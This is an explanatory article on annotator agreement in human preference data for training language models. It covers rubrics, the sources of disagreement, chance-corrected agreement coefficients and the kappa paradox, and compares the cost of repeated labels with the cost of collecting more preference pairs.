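# Annotator agreement, calibration and drift in human preference data

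## How preference data are collected and why annotators disagree

Human preference data record which of two language model responses people judge to be better. Developers use these data to adjust a model after its initial training on text, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay or recruit people, called annotators, to make the judgements. Annotators often disagree with each other, and at times with their own earlier answers. Developers measure this disagreement, try to reduce it by training annotators and giving them written criteria, and check whether standards shift over weeks or months of collection. All of this takes money that could have paid for more judgements.

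Preference data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and an annotator marks the better response. A campaign is an ongoing effort to collect these pairs, usually in batches.

### From prompt to label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the annotator guidelines for a dataset of some 40,000 pairs from the chip company NVIDIA. In one worked example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England as the winner.

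Prompts in that campaign came from public collections of real chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI instead had annotators rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate observations, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass. A raw count of pairs can therefore overstate how much information the data contain.

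Annotators judge responses by a rubric, the written criteria, scale and examples for the task. In the HelpSteer3 rubric, overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity; length and complexity mostly serve to break ties. Annotators are also meant to weigh errors by their impact, not their number. For example, if the user asked who won, a response that correctly names Spain but makes two other mistakes is better than one whose only mistake is naming the wrong winner.

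Annotators also rate how strongly they prefer a response. Wang and colleagues offered three degrees of "better" in each direction, no tie, and an option to reject both responses. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers required annotators to choose one response and rate their preference on four levels, the weakest of which was "negligibly better/unsure". *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, also describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

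The developers then check the labels. Suppose four annotators mark the Euro pair −2, −2, −3 and +1, where negative numbers favour the Spain response and the fourth annotator has only counted mistakes. Under the HelpSteer3 procedure, the developers drop the dissenting mark, average the three marks closest to one another to get −2.33, and record the pair as −2 after rounding. If the three closest marks still lie more than two points apart, or if any annotator rejects both responses, they discard the whole pair. Developers can also check the annotators' behaviour. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a much smaller study, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

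### From label to trained model

The surviving pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses and d = r(A) − r(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

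The right-hand side is the logistic function of d, the difference in scores. If the Spain response scores 1.5 and the England response 0.5, then d = 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks Spain is 0.73. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is 0.31 if the label favours Spain and 1.31 if it favours England. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so one reversed label shifts them nearly three times as much as one correct label on the same pair.

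The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. When annotators split on a pair, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds. A three-to-one split gives ln 3, or about 1.1, and an even split gives zero. The formula does not represent why annotators split, and in practice reward models may not capture the split either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Bradley-Terry models gave contested pairs score gaps about as large as those for pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label.

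The developer then trains the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher-scoring responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy departs from its starting point, partly to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main shortcut, skips the reward model and uses the same pairs to update the policy directly (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*).

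Developers collect preference data repeatedly because, as a policy improves, its responses stop resembling those in the old pairs, and reward models can quickly lose accuracy on the new responses. Meta's team therefore gathered fresh preferences on the latest version of Llama 2 before each new round of tuning. This repetition makes collection campaigns long and expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical multi-batch contract costs around $500,000, and that much of the data in the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

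### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from careless mistakes. One prompt in the data that Zhang and colleagues examined asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in modular arithmetic, and one response gave the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator who skims could easily prefer it. Liu and colleagues model the careless annotator as a coin flip. If careful readers would choose response A nine times in ten, and annotators flip a coin on a fifth of the items, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the best-fitting gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. A still scores higher, and further labels will confirm it.

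Other pairs are close to a tie. Two of OpenAI's early summarisation models condensed a Reddit post by a young man who was about to take a girl to the beach. One summary mentioned that he had met her a few days earlier and asked what to bring. The other mentioned that he was nervous, that it was his first date and that they would cycle there, and asked for tips. A reasonable reader could pick either. Stiennon and colleagues report that the project's researchers, who had written the instructions themselves, agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same policy, and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% where they had talked the comparisons over, but it is unclear whether discussion uncovered the better summary or just produced a common answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people who judge a pair again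 are also less likely to repeat a slight preference than a strong one. A wrong label on a near-tie should do little harm, since neither response is much worse than the other.

A third source of disagreement is the rubric, which annotators can read in different ways. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a user has just lost a job, the first might choose a page on unemployment benefits and the second a few kind sentences, and both would be following the rubric as they understood it. Annotators can also read the strength scale differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor gave mostly firm preferences, while those from a second vendor clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect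 that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but they also note that the second group worked on possibly easier prompts, so the cause is uncertain.

Finally, annotators can understand the task identically and still disagree because their values, history or culture differ. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Some people date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Labelling one answer as the winner discards the other. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses each won majority support.

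That percentage needs careful interpretation because participants accepted about 65% of everything they saw. If each acceptance were an independent draw at that rate, roughly 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The count still shows that a forced choice discards answers people find acceptable, but only the participants' written justifications can support the claim that shared cultural frames lie behind those answers.

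Zhang and colleagues made the best attempt to count how common each source of disagreement is, by hand-sorting disagreements in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Differences over the right length of a response contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Some cases had several causes. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotator error, but two features of their method limit that conclusion. They first excluded cases in which every annotator expressed only a slight preference, which removed many near-ties. Also, when three of them sorted the same new examples, they matched one another only moderately well, so diagnosing a disagreement is itself a matter of judgement.

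*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation, a division that may be more useful for training. Random variation, such as annotators' careless random choices, averages out as labels accumulate. Systematic variation is structure that a model can learn, whether or not the developer wants it to. For example, if a whole team habitually reads "helpful" as "informative", more labels from that team will only reinforce that reading in the reward model.

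### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which a label would recur if a second annotator judged the same pair of responses or the first annotator judged it again. Validity is the degree to which the label measures what the developer meant to measure.

Annotators can all agree and still be wrong. Writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. In a hypothetical preference pair based on this example, response A states the eligibility rules perfectly but omits the deadline, while response B includes the deadline but gets one minor rule wrong. The rubric asks for the more accurate response, by which the developer means the one a citizen could safely act on. Five annotators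 all take "accurate" to mean "free of false statements" and choose A, which is wrong by the developer's standard. Their pairwise agreement is 100%, and they would probably choose A again if asked a month later. A reward model trained on their labels learns that leaving out a deadline is better than making a small error about eligibility.

Consistency checks will not reveal that annotators are measuring the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a single annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can pass every repeat test. Detecting this error requires other methods, such as comparing how different groups respond to the same items or asking annotators what they thought the criterion meant. Validity still requires some reliability, because an annotator who flips coins measures nothing.

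Whether a label is valid also depends on the developer's purpose, which can change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair could properly receive opposite labels under the two instructions, so preference work seldom has an answer key. Agreement, raw or corrected for chance, can be calculated from two annotators' labels alone, but measuring validity requires an outside standard, and Liu and colleagues observe that preference items typically have no "true label" to serve as one.

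### Spending on agreement or on more pairs

Developers use calibration, gold items and anchor items to raise and maintain agreement. Calibrating annotators means getting them to apply a rubric in the same way (calibration can also mean the match between a model's stated probabilities and outcomes). In OpenAI's summarisation project, new annotators practised on a shared set of items, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Gold items have answers that the developer fixed in advance. Developers mix them into the ordinary work to check whether annotators are paying attention and following the rubric. Drift is a systematic change over time in how annotators would judge the same items. It can begin when new people join or when experienced annotators gradually change their criteria. Developers give annotators the same anchor items at intervals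 and look for changes in their answers, which can show that their standards have changed.

Each of these measures takes judgements or wages that could have gone to new pairs. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to compare annotators. Although they knew that a majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, against 72% for a single annotator, they usually collected one label per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues instead paid for three to five judgements on every pair. A budget of 30,000 judgements covers 30,000 pairs with one label each, or at most 10,000 pairs with three to five.

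A developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether spending money on agreement improves the trained model more than spending it on more pairs. The developer cannot tell this from agreement figures alone, because they rise when it catches slips or rewrites a vague rubric, but also when it hires annotators who share the same misunderstanding.

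## What the agreement coefficients measure

Two annotators who choose by coin flip will agree on about half of all preference pairs. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore weak evidence that annotators share a standard, although it would be stronger evidence on a task with twenty possible labels. Agreement coefficients rescale the agreement rate so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They differ in how they estimate chance agreement, and on some data that difference alone changes the result from 0.17 to 0.82.

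### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate, A, is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the number they both judged. If C is the agreement that chance alone would produce, most coefficients have the form

coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement coefficients, describes a coefficient's value as the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached.

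Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, applies to two annotators who have both judged every item. Its model of chance is two people who label at random, each in their own usual proportions. If annotator 1 gives label k to a share p₁(k) of the items, and annotator 2 to a share p₂(k), then

C = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k), summed over the labels

Suppose two annotators judge 100 preference pairs, and the software randomises which response appears on the left. They agree on the left response for 37 pairs and on the right response for 36, which makes 73 agreements. One annotator chooses left 51 times in all and the other 50 times. The agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46.

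The same judgements can produce a different kappa under different labels. Suppose each pair set a new model against an old one, and both annotators preferred the new model's response 80% of the time. If their choices are recorded as "new" and "old" instead of "left" and "right", they still agree on 73 pairs, but C rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.16. The left/right kappa compares the annotators with someone who picks a side at random, while the new/old kappa compares them with someone who picks the new model 80% of the time without weighing the responses. Left and right are the natural labels for a randomised pair, but kappa computed with them can't reveal shared shortcuts, and two annotators who always picked the longer response would have a kappa of 1.

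### Several annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to three or more annotators. The calculation starts from the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. If m annotators judge an item and n(k) of them give it label k, that share is

Σ n(k) × (n(k) − 1) / (m × (m − 1))

When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three annotator pairs agrees, so the item contributes 1/3 to the agreement rate. Three annotators who are unanimous on 60 of 100 preference pairs and split on the other 40 therefore have an agreement rate of 0.60 + 0.40/3 = 0.73. "60% unanimous" in one report and "73% agreement" in another may describe the same level of consistency. The calculation requires the same number of labels for every item, but different people can supply them.

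Fleiss estimated chance agreement by pooling all annotators' labels. If p(k) is the overall share of label k, chance agreement is C = Σ p(k)². With two annotators, the resulting coefficient is Scott's pi. Pooling matters when annotators lean in different directions. Suppose one annotator picks the left response 60 times in 100, the other picks it 40 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. Cohen's kappa is 0.42 and the pooled version is 0.40, because Cohen's formula discounts some disagreement as the result of the annotators' different habits. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when a small shared sample has to represent a large collection in which most items are labeled by one person, because any annotator's leaning is then a real source of inconsistency. They also note that the two versions seldom differ much in practice, and differ less as the number of annotators grows.

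Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the average distance between two labels on the same item to the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset, whoever gave them. Some labels can be missing, because any item with at least two labels contributes to alpha. If all different labels count as equally far apart, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. In the example of 100 preference pairs, a small-sample correction raises the value from 0.460 to 0.463. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used alpha to compare three people who had independently classified texts from 14 political science studies.

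On an ordered scale, some disagreements are worse than others. Alpha allows for this through the choice of distance. Quadratic-weighted kappa does the same for Cohen's version by squaring the gap between two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap on the same item) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

In quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, chance again means that each annotator labels at random in their own proportions. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this coefficient for ratings from 0 to 4 because a disagreement between 0 and 4 should count much more than one between 0 and 1. Squaring the differences makes it count 16 times as much. The paper also avoids Fleiss' kappa and alpha because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely judged the same sets of items. This second reason is puzzling, since alpha works well with sparse overlap, whereas Cohen's model of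 chance needs enough shared items to estimate each annotator's habits.

### The kappa paradox

Two annotators label 200 responses as safe or harmful. They both mark 165 as safe and 5 as harmful, and they disagree on 30, 15 in each direction. Their agreement rate is 170/200, or 85%. Each of them marks 90% of the responses as safe, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

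Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative. His model assumes that annotators guess on only some of the items and, when they guess, choose each label equally often. He estimates how much guessing occurs from how evenly the labels are spread. With two labels, one of which has the overall share p, the estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p), and half of the guesses match by luck. For q labels, the general formula is

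C = Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k)) / (q − 1)

In the safety example, the estimated rate of guessing under the model is 36% of items, and estimated chance agreement is 18%. AC1 is then (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.82.

As one label becomes more common, estimated chance agreement rises towards 1 in Cohen's kappa and falls towards 0 in Gwet's AC1. Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is the better choice for unordered labels, while Vach and Gerke (2023) have questioned whether it can replace kappa.

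Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa because, when one label dominates, annotators can agree often without being able to tell the labels apart. The real test is whether they agree on the rare label. In the example, each annotator marked 20 responses as harmful, and the other agreed on only 5 of them. That should worry a developer who wants to find harmful responses, but an AC1 of 0.82 would hide it. Two annotators who read nothing and each marked a random 90% of responses as safe would agree on about 82% of items, which gives a kappa of zero but an AC1 of 0.78.

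A kappa of 0.17 can also mislead readers into thinking that most of the labels are unreliable. When one annotator marks a response as safe, the other agrees 92% of the time. A table of the four counts shows this better than any coefficient, and Artstein and Poesio recommend publishing one. The dispute mostly doesn't affect preference pairs with randomised sides, because each label is used about half the time. All these models then give a C of about 0.5, and kappa, Fleiss' kappa, alpha and AC1 all come to about 0.46 in the earlier example.

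AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses. Each combination of two labels has a weight from 0 to 1, and A becomes the average weight. If T is the sum of the weights over all q × q combinations, then

C = T × Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k)) / (q × (q − 1))

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Annotators and gaps | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | None | Two, or an average over pairs of annotators | No |
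| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label shares | Two, both judging every item | No |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Each annotator's own label shares | Two, both judging every item | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label shares | Two or more, same number of labels per item | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled label shares | Two or more, gaps allowed | Yes, with a suitable distance |
| AC1 | Guessing on some items, all labels equally likely | Two or more, gaps allowed in later versions | No |
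| AC2 | As AC1, with partial credit | Two or more, gaps allowed in later versions | Yes |

Gwet (2019), in *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)*, released free software that calculates kappa, Fleiss' kappa, alpha, AC1 and AC2 with several sets of weights. A developer can easily use it to check whether a conclusion depends on which coefficient is used.

### Ties, forced choice and strength scales

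Allowing ties adds a third label, which changes both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 20 of 100 pairs a tie and split their other choices evenly between left and right. Both call a tie on 5 pairs, and exactly one of them calls a tie on 30. On the remaining 65, they pick the same side 55 times and opposite sides 10 times. The table gives several defensible agreement figures for these two annotators. The last row assumes that ties are not allowed and that an annotator who would have called a tie picks a side at random.

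| Treatment of ties | Agreement rate | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Tie as a separate third label | 60% | Cohen's kappa 0.38; AC1 0.41 |
| Tie as the midpoint between left and right | 60% exact | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.56; AC2 0.51 |
| Pairs with any tie dropped | 85% | Cohen's kappa 0.69 |
| Forced choice | about 72% | Cohen's kappa about 0.45 |

Fleiss' kappa and alpha are close to Cohen's kappa in the unweighted rows because both annotators use the labels in the same proportions. Alpha with squared distances is also close to quadratic-weighted kappa.

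Forced choice gives a higher kappa than the three-label version here because the annotators rarely called a tie on the same pairs. If they had agreed on the ties, forcing a choice would have replaced that agreement with random choices and lowered kappa. Dropping ties gives the highest kappa because it removes the hardest pairs. Coefficients from two campaigns are comparable only if both campaigns treat ties the same way.

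When annotators also rate the strength of their preference, measured agreement depends on the choice of coefficient and on how the options are numbered. Suppose two annotators use a six-point scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. They always prefer the same response, and each prefers the left one half the time, but one always says "much better" (−3 or +3) and the other always says "slightly better" (−1 or +1). Their kappa for direction alone is 1. If each point on the scale counts as a separate label, they never agree, and Cohen's kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa is −0.33 because it estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels, which makes that estimate greater than zero. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.60, but it falls to 0.38 if the developer numbers the options 1 to 6, because the gap between "slightly better" on the left and on the right shrinks from two points to one.

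The squared gaps also fit preference training badly. With scores from −3 to +3, a disagreement over whether a response is "slightly better" or "much better" counts as much as a disagreement over which response is slightly better. Only the second changes which response a developer records as chosen. Numbering the options 1 to 6 makes the mismatch worse, because the second disagreement then counts a quarter as much as the first. A developer who plans to discard the strengths should calculate agreement on direction first, and use a weighted coefficient separately to check whether annotators interpret the strength scale the same way.

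### Coefficients from small overlap sets

Developers usually estimate agreement from a small set of items that two or more annotators have judged. For Cohen's kappa on balanced preference pairs, the standard error is roughly √(A(1 − A)/n) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement, C is the agreement expected by chance, and n is the number of shared pairs. If two annotators agree on 73 of 100 pairs, kappa is 0.46 with a standard error of 0.089, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.63. A rise from 0.46 to 0.56 between two batches of this size could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side takes about 1,200 shared pairs.

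Skewed labels need more care because a few items carry most of the information. In the safety example, kappa's 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.36, even with 200 shared responses. Each annotator marked 20 responses "harmful", and they agreed on 5 of them. If they had agreed on 10, kappa would have been 0.44. Testing whether kappa exceeds zero does not help much, since a coefficient can be clearly above chance and still far too low to be useful.

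These intervals account for chance in which items the developer sampled, but not in which annotators judged them. *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) found this omission in all the variance formulas then in the literature. A developer who measures agreement between two annotators and applies it to a workforce of hundreds therefore has a wider margin of error than the formula gives. According to *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa*, the variance formula for Fleiss' kappa built into several statistics packages, including SPSS, is invalid for confidence intervals. A common alternative is bootstrapping, in which the analyst repeatedly redraws the items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the coefficient each time.

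The overlap set must also be a fair sample, with labels that annotators gave independently. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 developers kept the closest three of up to five ratings before calculating agreement. With only two possible labels, that procedure would produce perfect agreement even from random labels, because any five labels must include three that match. The effect is smaller on a five-point scale, but the coefficient still reflects agreement among the kept ratings more than agreement among the annotators. Choosing which items to rejudge by their original labels can also bias the coefficient. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the usual kappa can be too high or too low when exam boards select answers for re-marking by their first score.

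### Where the thresholds came from

Many reports describe a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which illustrated its methods with a study of multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. To name such values consistently, Landis and Koch divided the scale into steps of 0.2, with "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

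The stricter cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.667 come from content analysis, in which researchers label texts and draw conclusions directly from the labels. In a 1980 textbook, Klaus Krippendorff treated values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta introduced the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff proposed the lower figure very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In their own language projects, Artstein and Poesio found that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose. When they asked people to mark the passage that a word such as "that" referred to, alpha ranged from 0.12 to nearly 1 on the same answers, depending on how they measured the distance between two passages.

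For balanced preference pairs, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.667 requires 83%. OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other 65 to 80% of the time without discussion, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.3 to 0.6. A developer following the content-analysis rule would therefore have to reject these researchers' judgements, even though they wrote the instructions.

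A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how close the two responses are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators with the same underlying scores agree 61% of the time when the gap in score is 1, and kappa is 0.21. When the gap is 3, they agree 91% of the time and kappa is 0.82, though they are no more careful. A developer could pass the 0.8 threshold just by pairing good responses with terrible ones, even though a newer policy may mostly produce close pairs. The thresholds also don't measure how useful labels will be for training, which depends partly on whether the disagreements form a pattern that a model can learn.

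### Comparing agreement with a replication

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) report in *Cross-replication Reliability* that inter-annotator coefficients are typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for preference tests and 0.2 and 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments. They think fixed thresholds are too rigid for such subjective work, and suggest having a different group label the same items and judging the coefficient against that second set of labels.

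Their cross-kappa, κₓ, has the same form as alpha, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. Every comparison takes one label from each group, so the calculation ignores agreement within a group. Noisy labels within either group also pull κₓ down, so the researchers divide it by the groups' internal coefficients:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(internal coefficient of group X × internal coefficient of group Y)

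A value near 1 means that the two groups judge the items alike once the noise within each group is taken into account.

The researchers tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For sadness, internal kappa was about 0.51 in Mexico City and 0.52 in Budapest, and κₓ between them was 0.47, so annotators agreed almost as well between the two cities as within each one. For contentment, internal kappa was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but κₓ was −0.03. Annotators within each city were fairly consistent about contentment but had no detectable agreement with those in the other city. Anyone who had hired annotators only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen a "substantial" kappa and had no reason to suspect a problem.

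The same comparison could show that two vendors' annotators interpret "helpful" differently. For routine checks, Wong and colleagues propose that a trusted group, such as experts or the project's own researchers, relabel a random subset, with at least two labels per item. If the ordinary annotators agree far more than the trusted group does, they may be colluding or following oversimplified instructions. If they agree far less, the guidelines may be vague or the annotators may be more diverse.

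The method requires extra labels, and it cannot detect a misreading that both groups share. Its normalised value is also unreliable when internal agreement is low. For awe, the internal kappas in Mexico City and Budapest were both about 0.12 and κₓ was 0.08, which gives a seemingly high normalised value of 0.69. Small errors in any of those three numbers would change it a great deal, and Wong and colleagues left confidence intervals to future work.

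## What disagreement should cost in theory

If annotators make independent random mistakes, their agreement rate determines the effective number of labels, which is the number of error-free labels that would carry as much information as the noisy ones. A developer can use this number to compare the cost of raising agreement with the cost of buying more pairs, but only when the disagreement comes from random mistakes.

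### From agreement to an effective number of labels

Suppose every preference pair has one correct label, and each annotator independently records it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = 4p² − 4p + 1 = (2p − 1)²

On pairs with randomised sides, chance agreement is 0.5 and 2A − 1 is simply kappa.

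Now suppose a developer wants to estimate how strongly people prefer responses that include a worked example. Count each label for such a response as +1 and each label against it as −1. Random mistakes shrink the average by a factor of 2p − 1. The developer can scale it back up, but this also magnifies the random scatter by 1/(2p − 1). Scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so cancelling the extra scatter takes 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels. N noisy labels are therefore worth about

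N × (2p − 1)² = N × (2A − 1)

error-free ones.

At 63% agreement, p is about 0.755 and 100,000 labels amount to about 26,000 effective labels. At 73% agreement, p is about 0.84 and the same number of labels amounts to about 46,000. A developer at 63% would need about 177,000 labels to match that. Each extra percentage point of agreement adds 2,000 effective labels per 100,000, so the relative gain is largest when agreement is low. These figures come from a simple model, and nobody has measured them in a real campaign.

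These figures are also a best case, because the formula is most accurate when the correct labels are evenly split and overstates the value of noisy labels otherwise. If responses with a worked example are truly better 95% of the time, error-free labels hardly vary, while noisy ones still vary a lot. At 73% agreement, each noisy label is then worth about 0.14 error-free labels, instead of the 0.46 the formula gives.

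### The same scaling in preference training

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same scaling for direct preference optimisation. In their model, chance reverses each recorded preference with probability ε, the noise rate, so 1 − 2ε equals 2p − 1. They proved that the average reward of a policy trained with their corrected loss falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to

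(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n is the number of pairs. Keeping this limit constant as noise rises requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or about 2.2 times as many when ε is 0.16.

Their correction subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label and rescales the result. In the earlier example about the Euro 2024 winner, the ordinary loss was 0.31 for a label favouring the Spain response and 1.31 for one favouring England. With ε at 0.16, the corrected losses are 0.08 and 1.55. If Spain is correct and 84% of labels favour it, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as with error-free labels. However, the gap between the two possible losses grows from 1 to 1.47, so averaging out the extra scatter takes more labels.

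The bound gives a sufficient number of pairs but doesn't prove that fewer would fail. It also assumes that the developer knows the noise rate, that training adjusts only something like the model's last layer, and that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features well. Real training rarely meets all these conditions, so the result supports the general scaling more than any exact figure.

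Without a correction for wrong labels, collecting more labels reduces random error in a reward model but does not remove the bias. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a reward model on repeated labels for a single pair of responses with a certain winner, and reversed some of the labels. The model's predicted probability for the winner settled near 0.8 when 20% were reversed and near 0.6 when 40% were, instead of 1. The better response still scored higher, but only by about 1.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

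### Repeated labels or new pairs

A developer can also reduce errors by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for a majority's accuracy. With three equally accurate annotators it becomes

P(majority correct) = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.84, the majority of three labels is right 93% of the time. By the arithmetic above, that majority label is worth (2 × 0.93 − 1)², or about 0.74 error-free labels. Using the three labels on three different pairs instead gives 3 × (2 × 0.84 − 1)², or about 1.39.

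Three labels on one pair can still be the better purchase if the pair itself is expensive. Let c be the cost of producing a pair, measured in labels. A pair with one label costs c + 1 and yields 0.46 effective labels, while a pair with three costs c + 3 and yields 0.74. Triple labelling gives more information for the money when

0.74 / (c + 3) > 0.46 / (c + 1)

which happens when c is greater than about 2.3. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

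| Agreement rate | p | Worth of a majority of three on one pair | Worth of single labels on three pairs | Pair cost above which triple labelling pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.7 labels |
| 63% | 0.755 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.3 labels |
| 73% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 2.3 labels |
| 82% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.92 | 4.1 labels |

Pairs made from public prompts and automatically generated responses probably cost much less than 2.3 labels each. So if the mistakes were random, the three to five judgements on every HelpSteer3 pair provided less information than single labels on more pairs would have for the same money. Triple labelling makes more sense when a specialist has to write each prompt.

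Two changes make repeated labeling more worthwhile. The developer can collect a third label only when the first two differ, since two matching labels settle the majority. At 73% agreement, this takes about 2.27 labels per pair instead of 3 and lowers the break-even cost of a pair from 2.3 labels to about 1.1. Alternatively, the developer can collect all three labels and train on the actual votes, so that a 2–1 split counts for less than a unanimous vote. The three labels are then worth about 0.77, and the break-even cost is about 2.0.

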